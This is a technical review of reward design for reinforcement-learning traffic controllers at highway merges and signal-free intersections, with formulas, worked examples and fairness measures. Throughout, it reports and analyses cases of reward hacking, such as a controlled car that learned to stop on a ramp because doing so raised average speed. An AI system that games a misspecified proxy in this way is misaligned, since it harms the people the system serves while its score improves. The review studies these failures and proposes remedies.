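$$\bar v^{(i)} = \frac{L^{(i)}}{\min\bigl(T_f^{(i)},\,T_{\text{sim}}\bigr) - T_s^{(i)}}$$

$L^{(i)}$ is the distance car $i$ travels on the simulated road, $T_s^{(i)}$ is its planned entry time, $T_f^{(i)}$ is its exit time, and $T_{\text{sim}}$ is the end of the simulation. Blocking the entrance now lowers the score, because a car that waits 60 seconds to enter and then covers 700 metres in 35 seconds has a speed of 7.4 m/s instead of 20 m/s, and a car that never enters has a speed of zero.

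Travel time can be corrected in the same way. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), a study of traffic signals, measures travel time from each car's scheduled departure. If a car never enters, its travel time runs until the end of the test period. The study reports travel time for admitted cars separately, and interprets the main figure alongside the numbers of completed trips and cars that never entered. *Traffic Operations Measures of Effectiveness (MOEs)*, a guide for engineers, adds "latent delay" for vehicles that cannot enter and checks what percentage of the demand the road served.

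*Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) still uses average speed in its reward for a merge, with one average for cars on the highway and another for merging cars. A stopped ramp car therefore lowers the reward more than it would with a single average, but an average over cars on the road still leaves out cars that have not reached it.

### A reward for each car

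The policy in the merge experiment needed information from every controlled car. Cui and colleagues also trained a version in which each car acted on what it could sense itself and collected its own reward. Outflow did not work well here, since each car's rewards stop at the exit, before most of its effect on outflow. They used this instead:

$$r_{i,t} = \begin{cases} -\eta_1 + \eta_2\,\dfrac{\bar v_t}{V_{\max}} & \text{while car } i \text{ is on the road} \\[2mm] B & \text{when it leaves} \end{cases}$$

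The car receives a penalty of $\eta_1$ for each step it spends on the road, which Cui and colleagues call the selfish part of the reward. The part they call collaborative is $\eta_2$ times the average speed of all vehicles, $\bar v_t$, divided by the maximum speed. The two weights add up to 1, and $B$ is a bonus for leaving.

| $\eta_1$ (own time) | $\eta_2$ (everyone's speed) | Exit bonus | Left per hour | Average speed, m/s |
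|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 | 15.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,622 | 14.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 | 15.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,750 | 15.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 13.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 | 1.5 |

With the purely collaborative reward and no bonus, outflow fell to 271 vehicles per hour, about 17% of the outflow with human drivers. Cui and colleagues saw a controlled car stop so that merging vehicles could travel at full speed, which earned the controlled car more reward.

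The road as a whole slowed to 1.5 m/s, so this policy did badly even on the speed it was supposed to maximise. It seems to be a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes do not improve although a very different one would score higher. A rough calculation supports this. With a discount factor of 0.998 per half-second step, a car that crosses in 44 seconds at 16 m/s receives the equivalent of about 80 undiscounted steps at that speed. A car that stayed forever at 1.5 m/s would receive the equivalent of at most 500 steps at that speed, which is a total about 40% lower. Early in training, though, staying longer increases the reward, as it did at the bottleneck, and the algorithm may never reach the better policy.

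A bonus of 20 for leaving brought outflow back to 1,745. The best results came from keeping the bonus and giving 10% or 20% of the weight to everyone's speed. The difference between those two settings is too small to mean much, especially since Cui and colleagues say that training did not always reach these results. Similarly, in *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a reward that included human drivers' speeds led controlled cars to stop far from the junction, so the researchers added another reward term to prevent it.

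### Outflow can fail too

Cui and colleagues recommend outflow as the reward for open roads because keeping a car out eventually means one fewer car leaving. The resulting drop in reward comes quickly on a short road, but on a long road it can come too late to affect what the controller learns.

The test used a model of Interstate 696 in Michigan, simplified to one lane and one merging road, with 3.1 km of highway before the junction and 5.1 km after it. The requested inflows were the same as before.

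| Training on I-696 | Entered per hour | Left per hour | Average speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 2,185 | 937 | 16.27 |
| Outflow reward, whole road | 562 | 367 | 19.57 |
| Outflow reward, small merge, then used near the junction | 2,171 | 1,017 | 17.05 |

The policy trained on the whole road had the highest average speed and the lowest outflow of any policy in the experiment. Its reward was outflow, which was the right quantity, but the algorithm failed to maximise it. Cui and colleagues give three reasons: controlling up to 30 cars together creates far more possible combinations of actions, most of the cars affecting the reward are far from the junction, and the reward arrives late.

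Discounting greatly reduces the value of a departure when the delay is long. At the small merge, a car leaves about 6 seconds after passing the junction. With a discount factor of 0.99 per half-second step, its departure is still worth 89% of an immediate reward. On I-696, a car takes about 312 seconds to leave, and its departure is worth about 0.2% of an immediate reward.

Outflow also fails to reflect the queue outside if the run ends before the missing cars would have reached the exit. At the human drivers' average speed, a car takes about 505 seconds to cover the whole highway, and a run lasts 1,000 seconds. A car that enters in the second half will normally not leave before the end, so keeping it out does not reduce outflow.

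Cui and colleagues avoided this by applying the policy they had trained at the small merge only when cars were near the junction. Elsewhere, controlled cars drove like human drivers. Outflow was 9% above the human baseline, and training a policy from scratch for the same area did about as well. They had to choose in advance which part of the road mattered, which is easy with one junction but may be harder on a larger network.

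Rewards based on outflow, the number of cars leaving the network, can also lag behind traffic conditions at intersections. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, call outflow a "delayed indicator". They simulated a real intersection in Colorado Springs with human drivers and no traffic lights, and calculated Yan and Wu's reward, outflow minus collisions, as a jam formed. Average speed fell almost to zero while the reward rose, because cars that had already cleared the intersection were still reaching the edge of the network and adding to the reward.

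In a lasting jam, outflow would fall once those cars had gone. But Wang and colleagues point out that training runs often end because of congestion before the reward has registered it. Their own reward uses waiting time, which responds at once:

$$r = \pm\frac{w}{200} - c$$

Here $w$ is the average wait, in seconds, of cars travelling in the same direction as the controlled car. The sign is plus if the car goes and minus if it stops. The last term, $c$, is 1 if the car's movement conflicts with vehicles in the intersection and 0 otherwise. With an average wait of 50 seconds, the reward is 0.25 for going, −0.25 for stopping, and −0.75 for going into conflicting traffic.

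Under this reward, once the average wait exceeds 100 seconds, entering conflicting traffic scores higher at that step than stopping. Wang and colleagues use a separate rule that overrides the policy to stop the car from entering. When they removed this rule during training and relied on the reward alone, none of their algorithms learned to reduce waiting.

With at least 70% of vehicles controlled, their method beat the city's traffic signals at all four intersections used for training. At 50%, it did worse than the signals at three of them. These comparisons measure average waiting time, the same quantity as the reward, only within 30 metres of the intersection, which is about six cars per lane at their estimate of 5 metres per queued car. Drivers further back may have waited for minutes without adding to the measured wait.

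Outflow is only a rough guide to total travel time because it counts every departing car equally, however long it waited. *Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control* (2023) rewards the number of trips completed in each interval as a substitute for total travel time, and acknowledges that this may not minimise the total. The same outflow can also come from very different traffic conditions. For example, 1,600 vehicles per hour could be 20 vehicles per kilometre at 80 km/h or 60 per kilometre at about 27 km/h. Reporting speed and outflow together distinguishes the two.

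Most results also come from a narrow range of traffic. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021) notes that researchers have usually tested driving policies under the same conditions used in training. A policy that lets enough cars through when demand is 2,000 vehicles per hour may not do so at other levels of demand.

Even with both measures and varied traffic, total outflow does not show how many cars came from each road. With the outflow reward, 1,804 cars per hour left the small merge, while 2,000 per hour wanted to enter from the highway alone. A policy could therefore match that total without letting in any cars from the ramp. Cui and colleagues do not report the two streams separately. They chose to maximise outflow, but mention limiting the longest delay of any vehicle as another possible goal. This would be meant to prevent starvation,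 in which one stream waits very long because others always go first.

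## Why did a merging car learn to stop, and what other harmful policies have appeared?

In one simulation, a controlled car on a highway ramp learned to stop and stay there because the highway traffic then moved faster. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) recorded this policy in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* after they rewarded average speed, although they wanted a short commute time. Commute time is how long a vehicle's trip takes, including time spent standing still.

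### Small neural networks merged and larger ones stopped

Pan and colleagues used Flow and SUMO to simulate a highway with an on-ramp, where the human drivers followed the IDM. The policy was a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that are set by training. For each controlled car, the policy received the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind, and it returned an acceleration.

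Researchers trained neural networks of different sizes on the same reward. Across all their experiments, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Cars controlled by small networks merged and slightly slowed the highway traffic, while cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the ramp cars and no longer had to make room for them. Average commute time also rose sharply because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

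Past a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as freezing. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of how the next size up would behave.

Stopping takes little skill, so the larger networks were probably better at finding this policy, not at carrying it out. A car that drives slowly on the ramp lowers the average speed and still disturbs the highway when it merges. Policies between merging and stopping may therefore score worse than either, which would make stopping hard to discover through small changes to the policy. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

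Another experiment in the traffic simulation made the controller more capable by letting it set the cars' acceleration more precisely. Each acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount, which was then made smaller. As that amount shrank, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

Rewarding average speed did not always produce a bad policy. Pan and colleagues collected 23 policies of various sizes from this case, leaving out those that were hard to classify. One of the researchers compared the policies' true rewards and judged seven problematic and 16 acceptable. Their example of an acceptable policy was a neural network with a single layer of four units.

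*Correlated Proxies* reproduced the stopped car with a much larger network, which had four layers of 512 units each. Training started from a policy that imitated the IDM, so the car first drove like the simulated humans and then learned to stop. It also blocked the cars behind it on the ramp.

| Policy | True reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2,280 |
| Trained on average speed | −57,380 |
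| Trained on commute time | −930 |

These are medians over five training runs. Training on average speed made the true reward about 25 times worse than human-like driving, while training on commute time more than halved the loss. The figures don't indicate how often a car would learn to stop, because the researchers chose training settings that would make reward hacking occur.

Researchers still use the ramp from the original 2022 result as a test case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests a remedy on five simulations, including the ramp. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses it to test ways of writing rewards. In part of that test, the target reward was average speed, so a method could get a perfect score by reproducing the reward that led to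 the stopped car.

### Why stopping scores higher

Suppose 20 cars are driving on a highway at 20 m/s and one controlled car is about to join from the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 18 m/s. If it stops, the other 20 continue at 20 m/s. Each car has 600 metres to cover, and the simulation ends after 300 seconds.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 18 m/s | 19.05 m/s |
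| Average commute time | 33 seconds | 43 seconds |

When the ramp car stops, the average speed is $(20 \times 20 + 0)/21 = 19.05$ m/s, so stopping earns the higher reward. The 20 highway cars each take 30 seconds, and the ramp car is still waiting when the simulation ends, so the average commute time is $(20 \times 30 + 300)/21 = 43$ seconds. Stopping saves the highway drivers a total of 67 seconds, while the ramp driver loses 267 seconds.

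The two measures diverge because speed cannot fall below zero. A stopped car lowers the total by 18 m/s whether it waits ten seconds or an hour, but its commute time keeps growing.

Stopping does not always raise the average speed. Let $N$ be the number of cars on the highway, $k$ the number held on the ramp, $u$ the highway speed if they stay there, and $w$ the speed of all the cars if they merge. Stopping raises the average if

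$$\frac{N u}{N+k} > w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{w}{u} < \frac{N}{N+k}$$

With 20 highway cars and one on the ramp, the right side is 0.952, so stopping scores higher whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than about 5%. With 100 highway cars, a slowdown of just over 1% is enough.

The penalty for stopping grows as more cars are held on the ramp. With three, stopping earns a higher reward only if merging would slow the traffic below 17.4 m/s, although three merging cars would probably also slow it more than one. Once the ramp is full, the penalty stops growing because the average leaves out cars still waiting to enter. *Cooperative Cruising* (2024) proposes a correction for this flaw.

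Using average commute time as the measure protects the ramp driver only if the simulation runs long enough. In the example, merging and stopping give the same average if the simulation ends after 100 seconds. If it ended after 60, stopping would give the lower average, 31 seconds against 33. A designer who switched to commute time but kept the runs short could still train a car to stop.

The ramp policy was harmful because the car never merged, but holding a car back temporarily can improve traffic. Yan and colleagues found that some of their controlled cars learned to act like ramp meters, and their policies typically improved on human driving by 15–60%. If the ramp car in the example waits 20 seconds for a natural gap and then joins without slowing anyone, the average commute falls to 31 seconds. Any such wait under 70 seconds gives a shorter average commute than merging at once.

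### Would the desired-speed reward have prevented it?

Flow's desired-speed reward penalises uneven speeds, so it gives some protection against leaving the ramp car stopped. Suppose there are 21 vehicles and the desired speed is 20 m/s. If the ramp car merges and every vehicle travels 10% below the desired speed, the reward is 0.9. If it stops and the other 20 travel at the desired speed, the reward is $1 - 1/\sqrt{21} = 0.78$, so merging scores higher.

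Because the formula squares each car's shortfall, one car that is 20 m/s short counts as much as 100 cars that are each 2 m/s short. With more than 100 cars, stopping one of them scores better than merging, provided that merging would still slow them all by 2 m/s.

| Cars in total | Average speed if the car merges / stops, m/s | Desired-speed reward if the car merges / stops |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 18 / 19.05 | 0.90 / 0.78 |
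| 100 | 18 / 19.80 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| 400 | 18 / 19.95 | 0.90 / 0.95 |

More generally, suppose merging slows everyone by a fraction $s$. Under the average-speed reward, stopping one car scores higher than letting it merge when there are more than $1/s$ cars. Under the desired-speed reward, the threshold is $1/s^2$ cars. For a 5% slowdown, those thresholds are 20 and 400 cars. One merging car is unlikely to slow hundreds of others by that much for long, so the desired-speed reward is considerably safer here.

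A high target weakens this protection. If the designer sets the target at 30 m/s, merging with 21 cars scores 0.600 and stopping scores 0.608. In this example, stopping scores higher than merging once the target reaches about 27 m/s.

Penalties for other things can make stopping more attractive. One version of the merge reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reproduce has a penalty for acceleration as well as the one for short time gaps:

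$$\min\!\left(0.1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|a_i|,\;0\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the acceleration of controlled car $i$ and $M$ is the number of controlled cars. A car that stands still avoids both penalties.

If the only controlled car accelerates at 1 m/s² to join the highway, it loses 0.9 at each step, as much as the speed term earns in the example. If there are ten controlled cars and the other nine hold their speed, the average acceleration is only 0.1 m/s² and the acceleration penalty disappears. The same formula can therefore discourage merging in one simulation but not in another. A fuel penalty can also favour stopping, since a stationary car uses very little fuel.

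### A measure that worked for human driving

Average speed was a sensible initial choice. *Correlated Proxies* found that when the controlled cars imitated human drivers, higher average speeds clearly went with shorter commutes. But training on speed led to situations that people hardly ever create, such as a car parked indefinitely on a ramp. In those situations, a high average speed no longer meant a short commute.

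For each policy they trained, Pan and colleagues simulated 30 runs and calculated the Pearson correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The correlation was clearly positive in most of their cases, but training on the proxy could still do harm. It was negative only for the merge with average speed as the proxy.

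The positive result in *Correlated Proxies* and the negative one here are compatible, because the correlation depends on how the cars drive. A slow road is usually congested when everyone drives like a person, but once controlled cars sometimes stay on the ramp, the fastest runs are probably those in which they stay longest. A designer who checked average speed against commute time in ordinary traffic would therefore have been reassured, and training would then have made the measure misleading.

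### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in a reward. In misweighting, the reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong weights. In an ontological error, it uses the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, it measures the right thing in only some places or at some times.

They tested four flawed rewards in traffic. In each case, the true objective was to keep both commute times and accelerations low.

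| Kind of error | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong concept | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

A wrong weight in the reward can do harm. Suppose each lane change delays other drivers by five seconds in total, but the reward subtracts only one. A car that saves three seconds by changing lanes then adds two to its score, so training encourages such lane changes even though traffic as a whole loses two seconds.

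Penalizing acceleration too little did no harm, perhaps because smooth driving also shortens trips, as it did on the ring, so a policy that keeps traffic moving may accelerate gently anyway. More generally, Pan and colleagues found that flawed rewards did no harm when they correlated highly with the true reward. A wrong weight therefore matters most when the neglected goal conflicts with the others.

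Measuring speed only near the merge rewards the controller for moving delays elsewhere. Suppose five cars near the merge travel at 20 m/s because controlled cars are holding ten others further back at 5 m/s. The measured average is 20 m/s, but the average for all 15 cars is 10 m/s. If every car travelled at 14 m/s, traffic would be faster overall, but the score would be lower.

Pan and colleagues describe the cars' behavior in only one case, that of the stopped ramp car. For lane changes and for speed near the merge, they report that the true reward fell, but not what the cars did to cause it. To illustrate wrong scope, they also imagine a city that measures speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets, but they did not simulate this.

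Much of the evidence in their paper comes from the traffic cases. They tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations, which covered traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and a video game. Five of the rewards did harm, three of them in traffic, and three of the four sudden changes were also in traffic. There are too few examples of each kind of error to show which is the most dangerous.

### Advice based on one car's speed

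Another flawed reward comes from systems that advise a human driver how fast to go. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier system that recommended a speed for the driver to hold for a set time. The earlier system's reward counted only the advised car's speed.

Hasan and colleagues call this reward "mis-specified", since clearing congestion means all vehicles can travel fast. They say it also encourages tailgating unless the designer caps the recommended speed close to the best speed for the road. On their simulated ring of 40 cars, the best constant speed was 8.65 m/s. An advised driver who goes as fast as the system allows is driving at the right speed for everyone if the cap is near that figure, but would keep catching up with the car ahead if the cap were much higher. The tailgating claim comes from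 the reward formula, so it is weaker evidence than the stopped ramp car, which researchers saw in simulation.

Their replacement includes every car:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\alpha_{\text{speed}}\,v_i - \alpha_{\text{gap}}\,h_i\right) + \alpha_{\text{action}}\,\lvert a_t - a_{t-\delta}\rvert$$

The first part rewards the speeds $v_i$ of all $N$ vehicles and penalises their gaps $h_i$. In the last part, $a_t$ is the current advice and $a_{t-\delta}$ is the previous advice. The weight $\alpha_{\text{action}}$ has to be negative because Hasan and colleagues want small changes in advice, which drivers find easier to follow.

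They added the gap term to prevent tailgating, reasoning that if all cars keep the same short gap, the advised car cannot be the only one following closely. But on a single-lane ring the gaps always add up to the length of unoccupied road, so their average is the same however anyone drives. The term therefore cannot affect which policy scores best. On an open road the term would reward close following, whereas Flow's merge reward penalises it. They mention an alternative that uses only the gaps directly ahead of and behind the advised car, and those gaps can change.

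Any improvement on the ring must therefore come from the other changes, such as rewarding everyone's speed and giving steadier advice. Hasan and colleagues also trained the system with simulated drivers who took two to six seconds to react and did not follow the advice exactly.

They report improvements of up to 20% in simulation and 40% in a study with 16 people in a driving simulator. The measure was

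$$CF = \mu - \log_{10}\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the advised car's average speed and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its speed. Reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 m/s adds as much to this measure as driving 1 m/s faster. The new reward includes all drivers, but this measure still describes only one car. That matters little over a long run on a single-lane ring, but on a road where cars can overtake, the advised car could score well while the drivers around it lost time.

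A policy can also leave some drivers waiting even when its reward includes every driver. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), a policy trained without a fairness term left vehicles on one approach to an intersection waiting for 270 to 437 seconds.

### When training gets stuck

Controlled cars sometimes stop even though another policy would earn more reward. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a central planner for the automated cars at a four-way intersection. The planner's reward combines speed with penalties for harsh commands, idling, driving too close and colliding. It gives the speed of human-driven cars the same weight as that of automated ones to encourage cooperation.

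In training, the automated cars stopped far from the intersection, and the human drivers then drove through without any cross traffic. A single human driver on a side road could therefore seriously disrupt traffic on the main road, which had priority.

The researchers call this policy a local optimum, so better training might have led the cars at the intersection to drive on. For the ramp car in the worked example, however, stopping is the best choice when the reward is average speed, so better training would make stopping more likely.

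The researchers changed the reward instead. They added a "reluctance" penalty:

$$R_{\text{reluctance}} = -\max_{i}\; \mathbb{I}(i \text{ is leader})\;\mathbb{I}(v_i < 1\text{ m/s})\;\delta_i$$

Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_i$ is the distance from automated car $i$ to the stopping point at the intersection. The penalty applies only to a car that has no vehicle in front of it and is moving at less than 1 m/s. With a weight of 0.01 and distances in metres, the penalty per step is 0.5 for a car stopped 50 metres away, 0.05 for one stopped 5 metres away, and zero for one at the stopping point.

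This penalty affects where a car waits more than how long. A car at the stopping point could wait indefinitely without incurring it, and a car creeping forward at 1.1 m/s would avoid it at any distance. Because the formula uses the maximum, a second car that stops 40 metres away on another road adds nothing to the penalty for one that stops at 50 metres. These limits seem to have mattered little in the tests. As the share of automated cars grew, more vehicles got through, delays fell, and human drivers benefited almost as much as the automated cars.

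A merging car has also become stuck in this way. In *Act to Reason* (2021), a study of how drivers take one another's decisions into account, a simulated driver learned to merge from a ramp. During training, it would slow down or stop to wait for traffic, then sometimes stay on the ramp after the traffic had started moving again. The reward function penalised this, so the driver's reward fell suddenly, for example after about 200 and 900 rounds of one training run. The random actions included in training eventually got the driver moving.

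The training record can therefore help a designer find out why a car has stopped on a ramp. If the reward rose when the car began to stop, as in Pan and colleagues' case, the reward function is probably wrong. If the reward fell, the reward function may be fine and the training at fault. A steady reward is harder to interpret, because a car at a local optimum may never have tried anything better.

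### Penalties for standing still

More recent merging studies include reward terms that discourage cars from staying on the ramp. *Z-Merge* (2025) uses a "deadlock penalty" that grows as merging cars near the end of the acceleration lane, to discourage them from stopping there. It also penalises cars that lengthen the queue in that lane or on the main road before the merge. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* penalises the total time vehicles spend below a minimum speed and rewards the number that reach their destinations.

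*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) weights a term for completing the merge at 0.3 and the rest of the reward at 0.7. A collision scores −320. These terms are precautions, so they show what designers are trying to prevent, but they aren't evidence that another car learned to stop.

How well such a term works can depend on whether the controller receives it once or at every step. In the ramp example, stopping raises the average speed by 1.05 m/s. If new cars keep arriving and this advantage lasts for 300 steps, it adds up to 314. A one-off bonus for merging would have to be larger than that and grow with the length of the run. A penalty of 1.1 for every step the car stands still would be enough for a run of any length.

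## Who is made to wait, and can the reward limit it?

A penalty for standing still discourages waiting, but the controller can still choose which drivers wait. Those on ramps and side streets are likely to be chosen, because there are fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour use a main road and 50 use a side street. If a controller saves each main-road driver 4 seconds by holding each side-street driver for an extra minute, the total wait falls by 1,000 seconds an hour. A reward based on total or average waiting time would favour this exchange as long as each side-street driver waited less than 80 extra seconds.

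### Measures of fairness that disagree

Researchers can detect such losses in several ways, and may rank the same policies differently depending on which they use. Suppose 100 cars reach a junction, 90 on the main road and 10 on the side street. The table compares four policies, with waits in seconds.

| Policy | Main-road waits | Side-street waits | Average | Longest | Side-street average | Gini |
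|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road first | 5 each | 80 each | 12.5 | 80 | 80 | 0.54 |
| Equal waits | 20 each | 20 each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Groups first | 10 each | nine wait 10, one waits 120 | 11.1 | 120 | 21 | 0.10 |
| Everyone held | 90 each | 90 each | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all waits are the same and approaches 1 when one car does nearly all the waiting. Under "groups first", nine side-street cars arrive together and soon cross, but the tenth arrives alone and waits two minutes.

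Of the four policies, "groups first" has the lowest average wait but also the longest individual wait. Its average wait on the side street is nearly the same as under "equal waits". "Everyone held" has a perfect Gini coefficient because all drivers wait equally long, although every driver would wait less under "main road first".

*C-EQ-ALINEA* (Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues, 2026) connects these measures to theories of justice, which makes choosing one partly a moral decision. It associates the average with the economist John Harsanyi, the Gini coefficient with egalitarianism, and the largest delay with the philosopher John Rawls, who was concerned with the worst-off.

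*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* defines starvation time as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. It measures how long high average waits persist, not how long any one driver waits. If every car on an approach waits 65 seconds at a long red light, the starvation time keeps growing even though no car waits longer than 65 seconds.

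### Making long waits cost more

A reward can discourage long waits by charging more for each extra second. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, do this for a traffic light with the reward

$$r_t = -\sum_{n}\bigl(1 + \alpha\,(2d_n(t) - 1)\bigr)$$

where the sum covers all cars waiting at time $t$, $d_n(t)$ is how long car $n$ has waited so far, and $\alpha$ is the weight on fairness. A car that waits three time steps costs $(1+\alpha) + (1+3\alpha) + (1+5\alpha) = 3 + 9\alpha$. In general, a wait of $w$ steps costs $w + \alpha w^2$.

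With $\alpha = 0$, ten cars waiting 10 seconds each incur the same total penalty as one car waiting 100 seconds. With $\alpha = 2$, the value Raeis and Leon-Garcia tested, the penalty is 2,100 for the ten cars and 20,100 for the single car. In their simulations, this setting reduced both the longest wait and the wait that only 5% of cars exceeded.

The squared penalty discourages long waits but doesn't rule them out. In the four-policy example, "equal waits" scores better than "main road first" once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.03. But "groups first" still scores better than "equal waits" at any value of $\alpha$, because the 99 shorter waits outweigh the two-minute one.

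Raeis and Leon-Garcia also tried sharing throughput between roads. While both roads had traffic, the reward penalised deviations from a ratio of three main-road cars to two side-street cars. This ratio reflected average demand and kept the flow on the main road steady when traffic on the side street surged. Average waits on both roads were shorter than with either of two standard signal controllers. A fairness term can therefore protect the busier road as well as the quieter one, depending on the shares the designer sets.

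### Eighteen intersections without signals

The *Multi-Objective* study applied a fairness penalty to controlled cars on a simulated network of 18 intersections in Colorado Springs. Each controlled car decides whether to stop or go when it comes within 30 metres of an intersection. Its reward is

$$R = r_{\text{ego}} - 0.2\,\sigma_q^2 - 0.5\,r_{\text{threat}}$$

with a further penalty of 1 if a safety rule has to override a decision to go.

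The efficiency term, $r_{\text{ego}}$, depends on the wait in the car's own queue, as in Wang and colleagues' reward. The fairness term, $\sigma_q^2$, is the variance of the queue lengths on the eight approaches. The safety term, $r_{\text{threat}}$, applies when the car goes. It rises with the number of vehicles about to enter on conflicting paths and reaches its maximum of 1 at five vehicles.

The researchers compared this with ordinary traffic signals and with Wang and colleagues' earlier reward, which has no fairness term. That reward encourages a car on a busy road to enter the intersection no matter how long drivers on the side street have waited. The safety rule holds back cars that conflict with traffic already in the intersection, so a steady flow from one direction could keep cars from another direction waiting. This probably explains much of the starvation.

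Each simulation lasted 1,000 seconds, and the researchers measured the last 500. With signals, the starvation time was 500 seconds, the highest possible value. The table gives the results for controlled cars, averaged over ten runs.

| Controlled vehicles | Starvation, earlier reward (s) | Starvation, new reward (s) | Starvation, new reward and routing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 437 | 243 | 281 |
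| 50% | 344 | 255 | 211 |
| 60% | 270 | 229 | 177 |
| 70% | 272 | 196 | 109 |
| 80% | 330 | 192 | 152 |
| 90% | 375 | 140 | 70 |

The study reports that, compared with traffic signals, its method cut maximum starvation by 60–86% and average waits by 20–53%. The reduction in maximum starvation fell below that range at low penetration rates. With routing, it was 44% when 40% of vehicles were controlled and 58% when half were.

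The average wait across the network with signals was only 7.1 seconds, even though at least one approach averaged more than a minute throughout the measured period.

### How much did the fairness term contribute?

The last column of the table includes a second change, which sends controlled cars to roads that have too few of them. A central program predicts the share of controlled cars on each road and, where that share is below target, reduces the road length used by the cars' route planners. For example, a 500-metre road that is 20 percentage points below its target counts as 400 metres. A car can take the new route only if it is at most 20% longer than the original.

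At 90% penetration, the new reward reduced starvation from 375 to 140 seconds, and routing reduced it to 70. The reward accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement over the earlier method. At 60% and 70%, routing contributed slightly more than half of the improvement. At 40%, routing increased starvation, probably because moving the few controlled cars to some intersections left too few at others.

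Routing may also make people in controlled cars travel further so that other drivers wait less. The fairness measures leave out this extra travel because they cover only waiting at intersections.

How much the fairness term itself contributed is less certain, because the researchers introduced it together with the new safety term and extra information for the cars about conflicts, and did not test the reward without the fairness term. At 40% penetration, starvation fell by 45%, but the safety rule overrode nearly the same share of decisions to go (15.7%, down from 16.5%), so fewer conflicts cannot explain most of that improvement. At 90%, the share fell from 20.6% to 2.9%, so clearer intersections may have helped the side streets considerably.

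The fairness penalty is also small. If the queue lengths run from 0 to 1, their variance is at most 0.25 and the penalty is at most 0.05 per step, a twentieth of the penalty for an unsafe decision. The fairness penalty is about 0.02 when one of the eight approaches has a full queue and the others are empty, and zero when all eight are full. A single car on an otherwise empty side street adds almost nothing, however long it has waited, because the term measures queue length, not waiting time.

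Small penalties can still change behaviour when they apply at every step. But a run with the fairness weight set to zero would be much better evidence than the existing comparison.

### Separate weights for the highway and the ramp

At a highway merge, the designer can decide directly how much each road counts. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* gives different weights to its two average speeds:

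$$r_{\text{flow}} = 0.5\,\bar v_{\text{highway}} + 0.9\,\bar v_{\text{ramp}}$$

Raising the ramp average by 1 m/s adds as much as raising the highway average by 1.8 m/s, so this term would reward slowing highway traffic a little to help cars merge. In the earlier example of 20 highway cars and one merging car, leaving that car stopped on the ramp would add 1 point for the faster highway and subtract 16.2 for the ramp.

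Each weight applies to a whole road and is divided among the drivers on it. With ten cars on the highway and two on the ramp, each highway driver's speed has a weight of 0.05 and each ramp driver's has 0.45. If the ramp queue grows to ten cars, each ramp driver's weight falls to 0.09. To count every driver equally, a designer would have to change the weights as the number of cars on each road changed.

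The study does not test how much the weights matter. It uses only one pair of weights and does not report speeds separately for the two roads, and all 16 simulated vehicles are controlled. Other parts of the reward also protect slow cars, including a penalty of up to 3 points for each car below its desired speed.

### Does equal treatment cost throughput?

Raeis and Leon-Garcia see a trade-off between throughput and fairness in any scheduling problem. Their traffic light shows yellow for 3 seconds at every change and must keep each phase for at least 10 seconds. Giving a nearly empty side street frequent green lights therefore wastes time that a busy road could use. They warn that making all waits equal can reduce throughput.

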